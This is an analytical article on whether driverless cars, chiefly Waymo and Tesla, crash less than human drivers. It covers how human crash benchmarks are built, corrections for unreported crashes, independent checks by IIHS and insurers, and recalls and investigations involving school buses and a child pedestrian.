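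For a city with no record, Jang's model gives very wide ranges. In Miami the 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, and in Boston from 0.14 to 8.3. Denver's interval is narrower, at 0.2 to 3.9, because the city's streets resemble those of Austin and Phoenix. But the model's weather data leave out Denver's snow, and Waymo's crash comparisons come from cities that get hardly any snow.

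## Which human drivers should the car be compared with?

The calculations so far have taken the human crash rate as given, but nobody measures it directly. Researchers calculate it from police records and official mileage estimates, and their choices can double the result. They also have to decide whose driving to include, because a car that crashes less often than the average driver may still crash more often than a sober driver.

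Waymo's human benchmarks follow the method in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023). Its authors all work for Waymo, but they used only public data, so outsiders can repeat their calculations.

### Two cars, one crash

Waymo uses an example to show why the benchmark has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In it, two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash and two crashed vehicles in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes and one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi that travels 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet has a rate of one crash per 100 miles. Compared with the human rate of 0.5 crashes, the robotaxi looks twice as dangerous, although all three vehicles crashed once in 100 miles.

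Scanlon and colleagues found this mismatch in five earlier publications.

Police records leave out vehicles that touched nothing and count a parked car as an object rather than a vehicle. To match this human data, Waymo excludes crashes in which its car was legally parked or made no contact. This also leaves out collisions between other vehicles that a robotaxi may have caused by braking needlessly.

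### From a county to its surface streets

Scanlon and colleagues started with all crashes that police recorded in 2022 in the counties containing San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. They removed motorcycles and heavy vehicles, because robotaxis are passenger cars. Then they removed freeway driving, because driverless services at the time carried passengers only on surface streets. At each step they removed both the crashes and the miles driven. The last row of the table adds a correction for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police.

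| Crashed vehicles per million miles, 2022 | San Francisco | Phoenix | Los Angeles | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported, all vehicles and roads | 4.24 | 3.91 | 2.63 | 3.29 |
| Passenger vehicles only | 4.39 | 3.93 | 2.81 | 3.43 |
| Surface streets only | 5.86 | 4.31 | 3.39 | 4.10 |
| Injury crashes only | 3.98 | 1.24 | 1.54 | 1.21 |
| Injury crashes, corrected for underreporting | 5.82 | 1.81 | 2.26 | 1.76 |

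Excluding freeway driving raises San Francisco's human crash rate by a third, and the choice of location has an even larger effect. If a San Francisco fleet had three injury crashes per million miles, its rate would be 70% higher than the national average for human drivers but 48% lower than the rate for human drivers in the city.

In the table, 68% of the crashed vehicles on San Francisco's surface streets were in injury crashes, compared with 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that some of San Francisco's data is missing. California requires police forces to send the state their reports of injury crashes but not of crashes that only damaged property, and some forces send few or none of the latter. San Francisco's rate of 5.86 for all police-reported crashes is therefore probably too low. Waymo (2025) cites the missing reports in its release notes as a reason for concentrating on injuries and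 airbags. It moved its comparison for police-reported crashes from the main page to a download.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, later divided the benchmarks into eleven crash types. This lets an analyst compare, for example, how often a fleet and human drivers in the same area collide with cyclists.

### Crashes that nobody reported

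The correction for underreporting comes from a 2023 NHTSA report by Blincoe and colleagues, who combined a telephone survey, insurance records and police data. They estimated that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Police records therefore include about 68 of every 100 injury crashes, so dividing the recorded number by 0.68 estimates the true total, which is about 47% higher than the recorded number.

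Waymo's page cites the same report for two different estimates of how much underreporting there is in crashes that only damage property, 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. Scanlon and colleagues' paper supports the lower figure. It adjusts the national count of vehicles in these crashes from 6.19 million reported to an estimated 15.35 million, which implies that 59.7% went unreported. The 69.7% is probably a misprint, and using it would raise the estimate of these crashes by a third.

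Waymo's headline injury comparison uses only the 32% correction. Without it, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.57 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The true values may lie outside those ranges, because 32% is a national estimate and reporting habits differ between cities.

The uncertainty is far greater for minor crashes. An earlier study by Blanco and colleagues used video and sensors in volunteers' cars and estimated that 84% of property-damage crashes serious enough to report went unreported. The national benchmark for crashes of any severity is 19.8 per million miles using that estimate, compared with 8.9 using Blincoe's.

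For San Francisco, the two corrections give 17.6 and 10.5. But Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* found a rate of 64.9 for the city's human ride-hail drivers, based on 5.6 million miles of recorded driving. Ride-hail drivers may crash more often than other drivers, but Scanlon and colleagues also point out that the study's threshold for excluding light contacts is unclear. Any comparison of minor crashes between robotaxis and human drivers therefore depends on a human rate that could be wrong by a factor of six. Waymo dropped this comparison in 2025, after NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes.

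Instead of estimating how many human crashes go unreported, analysts can exclude the automated-car crashes that a human driver would not have reported. IIHS researchers did this by considering the type of impact, the damage and the injuries in each crash, according to Carrier Management (2026). This method relies on the researchers' judgement about what a reasonable driver would report, rather than on an uncertain multiplier for unreported crashes.

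Another option is to compare only severe crashes, which people report more reliably but not always. When San Francisco's health department checked hospital records, it found no city police report for 39% of vehicle occupants, 28% of pedestrians and 33% of cyclists with severe injuries from crashes. Waymo does not correct its serious-injury benchmark for unreported crashes, which probably makes the benchmark too low and understates Waymo's advantage, since a robotaxi company is unlikely to leave such a crash unreported.

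### Weighting the streets

Some streets within a county are much riskier than others, and a taxi service goes where its customers are. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, divided each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculated a human crash rate for each cell. They then averaged these rates, giving each cell a weight equal to the miles Waymo had driven there:

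benchmark = Σ (Waymo miles in cell × human crash rate in cell) / Σ (Waymo miles in cell)

The result estimates how often human drivers would crash if they drove in the same places as Waymo's cars.

Suppose human drivers cover 20 million miles downtown, with eight crashed vehicles per million miles, and 80 million miles in the suburbs, with two. Their overall average is 3.2. If a self-driving fleet drives half its miles downtown, its benchmark should be 5, the rate for human drivers with that same split. A fleet with four crashed vehicles per million miles would have a rate 25% higher than the overall human average but 20% lower than that benchmark.

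Chen and colleagues applied the method to 21.9 million Waymo miles driven up to June 2024. It raised the human benchmark by 10% to 47% in San Francisco and by 12% to 20% in Phoenix, depending on crash severity. In Los Angeles the change ranged from a 7% fall to a 34% rise.

The adjustment usually favours Waymo, so outsiders have good reason to check it. Waymo publishes the mileage and crash counts for every cell. The weakest input is human traffic on minor streets, which the road-by-road data largely omit. A cell full of small residential streets can therefore look riskier than it is, because its crashes are divided by too few miles. Waymo's miles are concentrated in commercial areas and on the routes between them, so this error probably doesn't make its cars look safer than they are.

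### Differences that remain

The mileage data behind the benchmark are annual averages, so they don't show how much people drive at two in the morning, when crash rates are higher. When Chen and colleagues used 2016 figures for San Francisco that were broken down by time of day, the benchmark changed by between −2% and +16%. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues have since used a new source of mileage data to build benchmarks for different hours and days (*Do time of day and day of week matter*). Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues have added freeways (*From Stoplights to On-Ramps*).

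The benchmark is also based on human driving in 2022, while most of Waymo's miles are from 2025 and 2026. US road deaths per mile fell by about a tenth from 2022 to 2024. If the injury crash rate fell as much, the old benchmark makes Waymo look slightly safer by comparison, but far too little to explain a gap of 82%.

Empty cars are a larger problem for injury comparisons, because they have no occupants to hurt. Jang found that someone was hurt in 14% of driverless crashes when the automated car was empty, in 44% when it was occupied, and in 66% of comparable crashes involving human-driven cars. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in crashes that deploy an airbag is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to explain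 most of Waymo's advantage.

### The RAVE checklist

In January 2024, researchers from Waymo, Cruise, IIHS, insurers and universities met in Washington to discuss how to make such comparisons fairly. Some of them later wrote *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), which contains 15 recommendations. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation, which means judging a fleet by the crashes it has already had.

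Most of the advice on method follows from the problems above. Analysts should match the human and automated data on crashes and mileage. Where they can't remove a bias, they should test how much it matters or choose the assumption that makes the automated cars look worse. They should prefer outcomes that anyone can observe, such as an airbag opening, and treat corrections for underreporting as a further source of error. They should also calculate the statistical uncertainty.

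For transparency, researchers following the checklist should name their data sources, describe both groups of vehicles and the service under study, and state the study's limitations. They should document each step so that someone with the same data could repeat it.

The remaining recommendations are that researchers build on earlier work, ask a specific question and draw no conclusion broader than that question. For example, a fall in minor crashes does not establish an equal fall in deaths, and tests with a person behind the wheel do not show how a car performs without one.

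The checklist also recommends giving rates as crashes per mile, because miles per crash can mislead. Suppose one fleet has a crash every million miles in a place where human drivers have one every 750,000. A second fleet, in a more dangerous place, has a crash every 500,000 miles where human drivers have one every 250,000. Both fleets go 250,000 miles farther between crashes than human drivers do, but the first has cut the crash rate by a quarter and the second by half.

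Waymo says that its research complies with the checklist, which its own staff helped to write. IIHS and several universities were also involved, so it is more than a company standard. The checklist leaves the choice of human drivers to the researcher, but requires a research question precise enough to make that choice clear. This rules out "Is a particular ADS safer than human drivers?" as too broad.

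### Sober drivers, new cars and taxis

Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers. To calculate a crash rate for sober drivers, an analyst would need their number of crashes and their mileage. Police can record intoxication after a crash, but nobody records how many miles people drive drunk.

Excluding drunk drivers from the comparison lowers the human crash rate more for fatal crashes than for injury crashes. If drunk drivers drove 1% of all miles but accounted for 10% of injury crashes and 30% of fatal ones, excluding them would lower the human rate by 9% for injury crashes and 29% for fatal ones. A fleet with an injury crash rate 5% below the human average would then be worse than sober drivers. Waymo's injury crash rate would still be 64% lower than that of drivers who crashed half as often as the average.

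Newer cars have better brakes, structures and warning systems, so comparing robotaxis with all cars attributes some of the vehicle's own safety to the automation. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined liability claims over 25 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims than all human-driven cars and 86% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. For bodily injury, the figures were 92% and 90%. These percentages imply that human drivers of the newer cars had roughly 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Waymo's advantage is large in either comparison, but a fleet with only 10% fewer claims than drivers in general would have no advantage over human drivers of newer cars.

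Taxi and ride-hail drivers may be the closest match, since they do the same job on the same streets and robotaxis often replace them. According to Waymo, no public source gives their crashes and mileage across the full range of severities. Cruise's figure of 64.9 does not provide this breakdown, because it covers crashes of every severity in one city, with no clear lower limit on severity.

In simulation, Waymo uses a stricter comparison called NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"). It models how an unimpaired person would respond to a developing collision if they were already looking at it. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) describes this driver as always attentive. A real driver who is checking a mirror when the car ahead brakes may lose half a second. The NIEON driver avoids that delay but still takes as long to react as an attentive person would.

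No real person drives like that all the time, so there are no NIEON miles from which to calculate a crash rate. The model also covers only the response to a conflict that has already begun, so it does not show whether a careful driver would have avoided the conflict by slowing down earlier.

### The case for the average driver, and for a better one

Comparing automated cars with the average driver estimates how crashes on today's roads would change if the cars replaced human driving. Researchers have long judged safety technology such as automatic emergency braking this way, and data on average drivers already exist. Waymo also argues against waiting for perfection, citing a RAND study that modelled the release of automated cars at different levels of safety. In the model, releasing cars that were only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

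But comparing robotaxis with the average driver measures their safety benefit correctly only if they replace average driving. Suppose the average driver has four crashed vehicles per million miles, careful drivers have two, and a robotaxi has three. Replacing average drivers with robotaxis would then lower the crash rate by 25%, while replacing careful drivers would raise it by 50%. Outside a bar at closing time, a robotaxi may replace people who drive far worse than average, so the benefit would be larger than in a comparison with the average driver.

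The comparison also assumes that each robotaxi mile replaces one human mile. Nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were driven without passengers, so a five-mile ride can require almost ten miles of driving. If the passenger would otherwise have driven their own car, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes per mile would be a reduction of about 64% per trip. With the same share of empty miles, a fleet that was only 40% safer per mile would cause more crashes than it prevented.

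At 82% fewer crashes per mile, Waymo's cars would increase total crashes only if they drove more than about 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced. Waymo incorrectly says the threshold is a rise of more than 80% in total driving, which understates its case.

The argument for a stricter standard is that the average human crash rate includes drunk driving, which is illegal. Careful, sober drivers therefore can't use that average to judge whether switching to a robotaxi would lower their own risk.

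Scanlon and colleagues accept that idealised benchmarks may be closer to what society expects of a competent driver. But nobody has yet estimated how many miles careful people drive, so analysts can compare crash rates only with broader groups, and have to use models such as NIEON to compare the car with a careful driver. The average driver is therefore the better benchmark for measuring a fleet's effect on a city, and a careful driver for deciding whether a particular car should be on the road.

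### Careful and competent drivers in law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses both standards. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorised automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. A car that matched the average driver could fall short of the first aim, because the average includes people who are neither careful nor competent.

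The phrase "competent and careful driver" comes from the law on human drivers. In Britain, a person commits careless driving if their driving falls below what would be expected of such a driver. Courts judge one instance of driving at a time, so they have never needed to know how often competent and careful drivers crash. But a regulator that has to approve software before it carries passengers needs a standard it can test.

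UN Regulation No. 157, the first UN regulation on automated driving, includes guidance that compares the car with a competent and careful human driver. The regulation covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads, and it forbids them to cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To help decide what is preventable, the guidance models a driver with fixed reaction times. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car travels about 42 metres in that time. If the model driver could have avoided the collision, the automated system should avoid it too.

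## Do driverless cars crash less than people?

Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on city streets, and the difference is too large for luck or the known flaws in the human benchmarks to explain. We can't tell from public data whether the same is true of most other fleets.

The table compares Waymo's crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The 95% intervals use the Poisson model and cover only random variation in Waymo's count, not errors in the human benchmark.

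| Crashes to June 2026 | Predicted for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 57 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Airbag opens in the Waymo | 286 | 13 | 95% | 92–98% |
| Any injury | 1,023 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Any injury: Phoenix | 180 | 52 | 71% | 62–78% |
| Any injury: San Francisco | 553 | 55 | 90% | 87–93% |
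| Any injury: Los Angeles | 167 | 58 | 65% | 55–74% |
| Any injury: Austin | 68 | 11 | 84% | 71–92% |
| Any injury: Atlanta | 56 | 7 | 87% | 74–95% |

Waymo drove 30% of its miles in San Francisco, but the city accounts for more than half of the injury crashes predicted for human drivers. Without San Francisco, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 73% instead of 82%.

Driverless cars' safety advantage has changed little as the fleet has grown. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. Their later peer-reviewed study covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes by type. According to Jang, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

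### Which crashes the cars avoid

Waymo's data to June 2026 show the same pattern. The table covers crashes in which anyone was hurt.

| Type of injury crash | Predicted for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles collide at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| One vehicle runs into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
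| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99% |
| Vehicles collide side to side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Secondary crash, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% | 37–73% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

Almost half of the injury crashes that Waymo avoided would have happened at intersections. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of the injury crashes it still has, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. In the airbag data, Waymo had nine head-on crashes against a predicted 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

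In most rear-end collisions involving a Waymo, another driver hit the Waymo from behind. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

Jang measured the same imbalance across all US operators. When two human-driven cars collide this way, one strikes the other, so human drivers as a group strike and get struck equally often. Driverless cars struck another vehicle 0.12 times for each time another vehicle struck them (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), counting only crashes with an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment.

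If that ratio held for Waymo's 88 injury crashes, its cars would have been the striking car in fewer than ten and been struck in nearly 80. Human drivers would have had about 85 of each. On this rough estimate, Waymo's cars seldom hit anyone but are hit almost as often as human-driven cars.

Even when the driver behind is not paying attention, a robotaxi may contribute to a rear-end crash by braking abruptly. Jang looked for signs of this in whether the cars were moving at impact. About 52% of the driverless cars that were rear-ended were stationary, compared with 65% of the human-driven cars, and Jang concluded that the data did not show a braking problem. But a car hit during sudden braking is usually still moving, so these figures can't rule out abrupt braking as a cause.

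### Comparing crashes without mileage

Most operators don't publish how far their cars drive, so Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares what kinds of crashes happen rather than how often they happen. It compares 828 crashes of automated cars from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-recorded crashes. Jang used a language model to classify each automated-car crash by type from the company's narrative.

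Two types of crash consistently made up a smaller share of crashes among driverless cars than among human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the share was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on how Jang defined a reportable crash and weighted the human sample. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the range was 0.23 to 0.46.

A smaller share of single-vehicle crashes does not prove a lower crash rate. If a fleet had the usual number of single-vehicle crashes but twice as many of every other kind, the single-vehicle share would also fall by about half. Jang's results therefore support the mileage studies only on which kinds of crashes the cars avoid most.

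The single-vehicle finding is the better supported of the two. Jang checked the language model against the crash forms and found that it had put too many driverless crashes in that category, so the true share is probably even smaller. The forms don't contain enough detail to check the turning crashes the same way, so Jang counted every crash involving a left turn or U-turn as a cautious upper limit. With that count, the difference disappeared when Jang weighted the human sample to resemble the conditions in which the automated cars drove.

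An older study appears to contradict the result for turns. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 accidents involving automated vehicles with 35,113 involving human drivers. As Jang reports, it found automated vehicles less likely to have an accident than human-driven ones in most matched scenarios. But their odds of an accident were 1.98 times as high when turning and 5.25 times as high at dawn or dusk.

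The sample combined driver-assistance systems, which a person supervises, with automated driving systems, so it is weak evidence about driverless cars. It also contained only accidents, so if automated cars did an unusually large share of their driving at dusk, they would appear in more of the dusk accidents even if they were no more dangerous then.

### The IIHS study

The best check from outside the company is a study that IIHS published in July 2026. Its researchers started with the federal crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies filed from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents off public roads, cases in which the automation was off, and reports that did not describe a real crash, which left 736 crashes.

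They then read the narratives to decide which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted a crash as reportable if an airbag had opened, whatever the other damage, and as unlikely to be reported if someone had complained of pain but left the scene. According to IIHS, 22% of the crashes were reportable by this standard: 89 involving Waymo, 50 involving Cruise, ten involving Zoox and ten involving other companies. The low share is plausible because many of the crashes were very light. In 41% of Waymo's collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

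Waymo had 89 reportable crashes, 64 of them in driverless operation over about 50 million miles. Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same places and years, and at their crash rate Waymo's driverless cars would have had about 200 such crashes. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of roughly 59% to 75% that reflects chance variation in its crash count. It had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile.

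The results varied between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. Waymo began limited service in Austin only in 2024, and IIHS describes the sample as relatively small. In Waymo's data to June 2026, its cars had 11 injury crashes in Austin where human drivers would have had 68. The earlier Austin result was therefore probably mostly chance, although the comparison is imperfect because IIHS also counted crashes without injuries.

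The method's main weakness is that companies write the narratives. Jang found that these often leave out facts recorded elsewhere on the form, including 18% of airbag deployments. Jang's own rules for reportability, which offer a separate check on IIHS's judgements, classed 27% of a similar set of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable. If IIHS undercounted Waymo's crashes to the extent this suggests, the true number would be about 79 instead of 64, and Waymo's rate would be 60% lower than the human rate.

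A harsher test would also count the crashes that IIHS judged not reportable if police were involved, which Jang reports was true of 16% of them. About 390 of the 455 driverless Waymo crashes in Jang's data for those years would fall into the not-reportable group, so the test would add about 63 crashes. That would double Waymo's count, but its rate would still be more than a third below the human rate. This probably overcorrects, because an officer can attend a minor crash without filing a report.

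### Why the San Francisco figures differ

IIHS found a 35% reduction in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. Waymo's adjustments to the human benchmark explain little of this gap. Scanlon and colleagues estimate that human drivers in San Francisco have 3.98 injury crashes per million miles, before any correction for unreported crashes or for the streets Waymo uses. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 83% lower.

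A more likely explanation is that IIHS also counted crashes that only damaged property, and San Francisco's police data probably leave out many of these. Waymo's total does not have this gap, because IIHS took Waymo's crashes from the federal reports.

Injury crashes make up 68% of San Francisco's recorded crashes on surface streets. If their true share were 29%, as in Phoenix's records, the city's human crash rate would be about 2.3 times the recorded rate. The 35% reduction IIHS found there would then be about 72%, close to its results for Phoenix and Los Angeles. A dense city with many pedestrians may really have a higher share of injury crashes, so the best estimate is probably between 35% and 72%.

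IIHS and Waymo get similar results when they count the same outcome. Across all the cities they studied, IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes and Waymo reports 82% fewer.

### Can outsiders trust the data?

IIHS is independent of Waymo, but it used Waymo's mileage figures and crash reports. The mileage error would have to be very large to reverse the result. If Waymo had driven only half as far as it says, its injury crash rate would be 1.34 per million miles, still 64% below its human benchmark. Unreported crashes are harder to detect, and the Cruise case shows that a company can mislead regulators about a serious crash.

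Insurance claims offer a partial check because people outside the company file them. Jang reports that in Swiss Re's study of liability claims, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles. The study estimated reductions of 88% and 92% compared with human drivers, which implies that human drivers would have had about 75 and 25 claims over the same distance. The 95% intervals for these reductions are about 77% to 95% for property damage and 71% to 99% for bodily injury, accounting only for chance in Waymo's small counts.

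Swiss Re's earlier peer-reviewed study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property claims and no injury claims. Claims leave out most crashes in which another driver was clearly to blame, such as when someone hits a stationary Waymo. They can help us judge whether Waymo causes fewer crashes, but not how often people get hurt in crashes with its cars.

The study of 25.3 million miles also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's advantage over these newer cars was almost as large, so little of the advantage comes from robotaxis being newer than most cars.

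### Freeways, mapped areas and weather

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, because it has too few freeway miles to analyse. Its results therefore don't measure how safely its cars drive at 65 mph on freeways, where crashes are less frequent but often more severe.

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because the software could enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix. On 30 November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the company had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles after its cars entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

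Waymo's cars also stay within mapped service areas. The benchmark partly accounts for this by giving more weight to the human crash rate in the places where Waymo drives most. But within each small area, a car can still take an easier route than a person would. If Waymo avoids left turns across fast traffic, for example, it will have fewer turning crashes even if it makes those turns no better than people do. Passengers still benefit from the safer route, but the crash rate would rise if the service had to use the harder roads it now avoids.

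Weather limits the result more severely. None of Waymo's five areas gets much snow, so neither the cars' record nor the human benchmark covers driving in it. Heavy rain has also revealed a flaw in the cars. Waymo disclosed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads they might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, even after detecting that it could be impassable. A car that enters deep water can lose control.

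### Passing stopped school buses

Crash rates don't count dangerous driving that causes no crash, such as passing a stopped school bus. Drivers must stop because children may cross the road in front of the bus, which hides them from other traffic. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025, after one of the company's driverless cars passed a school bus with its stop arm extended. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

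Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus could drive on before the bus had turned off its red lights or folded its stop arm. Waymo updated the software on 17 November and said its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo had told it of software changes, and asked the company to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times.

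Another incident in Austin, on 12 January 2026, shows how remote help can fail. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes, reconstructed it from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading students. The car then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

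In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had fixed the fault. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's schools had documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's had documented six. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

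These numbers show that the update did not solve the problem, but they don't establish that it made the cars worse. The fleet was growing and schools had begun to watch for violations, so reports would have increased even if the rate per mile had stayed the same. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is weak evidence that the problem is fixed, since schools close for the summer and police don't cite every violation.

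To test Waymo's claim that its cars do better than human drivers, researchers would need to know how often each group passes a stopped bus when it encounters one, which they can't work out from crash data.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), says she had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the SUV in front. The Waymo was travelling the other way at 17 mph. It braked but struck her with its front right corner. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

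The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car showed appropriate caution when children were arriving at a nearby school. A car that brakes firmly after a half-second delay needs about eight metres to stop from 17 mph but less than four from 10 mph. A careful driver who saw the queue of parents' cars might have slowed before any child appeared.

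In Waymo's statistics, a crash like this adds one pedestrian injury to a total far below the 93 predicted for human drivers. The low total is encouraging, but it does not show whether this car should have been going more slowly. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of this crash or of the school-bus incidents.

Some investigations of Waymo have ended without further action. NHTSA opened one in May 2024 after receiving reports of minor collisions and possible traffic violations; 17 of the 22 reports involved a collision. It closed the case in July 2025, citing two recalls and its analysis of the data, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

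### Zoox and the Chinese operators

Zoox's crash rate is unknown because the public record includes its crashes but not its mileage. IIHS found ten police-reportable crashes from 2021 to 2024, some of which may have happened with a person supervising. Zoox's rate would be close to the national human rate of 3.3 per million miles if its cars drove three million miles in those years, but three times as high if they drove one million. IIHS could not calculate a rate for Cruise either, because only Waymo, among the companies it studied, provided driverless mileage.

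Jang's method offers limited evidence about these other fleets. Driverless cars other than Waymo's rear-ended another vehicle about 0.14 times for each time another vehicle rear-ended them. The 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.45, all of it well below the human ratio of one. However, most of these crashes probably involved Cruise, which no longer operates, and the ratio doesn't measure how often the cars crashed overall.

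Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide carry passengers in Chinese cities, where the US reporting order does not apply. They do not appear to publish crash and mileage records that outsiders could compare with a human benchmark. Outsiders can't judge these companies' safety from Waymo's results either, because the Chinese companies use different software on different roads.

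## What do Tesla's safety figures show?

Tesla has two safety records. One covers private cars using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that owners have used for billions of miles. The other covers Tesla's robotaxis, which by the end of September 2026 had driven about two million miles with no safety monitor in the car.

Tesla has enough supervised driving data to give fairly precise crash rates, but those rates reflect the car and the person supervising it working together. Its robotaxi data comes closer to measuring the automation alone, but there is still too little of it to establish whether the cars are safer than human drivers.

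### How Tesla counts collisions

Tesla's cars record collisions automatically, so its counts don't depend on anyone calling the police. *Article 39*, an online dashboard of evidence that Tesla prepared for European regulators, defines a collision as "major" if an airbag or another single-use restraint fires. A collision is "minor" if no such restraint fires but the impact changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds.

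Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. This includes crashes in which the driver grabs the wheel at the last moment. But the federal crash-reporting order uses a 30-second window. If FSD chooses the wrong lane and the driver takes control ten seconds before a crash, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving.

These thresholds suit collisions between vehicles better than collisions with people. If a two-tonne car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the impact itself slows the car by less than 2 km/h. Unless a restraint deploys, the crash may fall into neither category, even if the pedestrian dies.

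### The US average

Tesla's best-known claim compares FSD with all American driving. According to Particle.news' *Tesla FSD Passes 10 Billion Miles With Consumer Autonomy Still Distant*, the company reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD and one per 660,000 miles for typical US driving, an eightfold difference.

Tesla calculates the US figure from two federal sources. It divides the total miles driven in all vehicles by the estimated number of vehicles in police-reported crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. That count can include a car towed for a bent wheel with no airbag deployed, and it includes vehicles that drove away from a crash in which another was towed. Tesla would not count either case as a major collision in its own fleet.

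Waymo's human benchmark suggests that this makes Tesla's US average too high. The benchmark implies that an airbag opens in the driver's own vehicle in about 1.05 crashes per million miles. Tesla's average is equivalent to 1.5 per million, even though it includes highways, where crashes are less frequent than on the city streets in Waymo's benchmark. Unreported crashes have the opposite effect, as Tesla points out, but severe crashes are less likely to go unreported.

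The federal sources also don't separate highways from other roads the way Tesla does, so the company splits the US average using the proportions in its own manually driven fleet. It estimates the US rate of minor collisions the same way. Those separate averages are based partly on Tesla's data, so they aren't an independent check.

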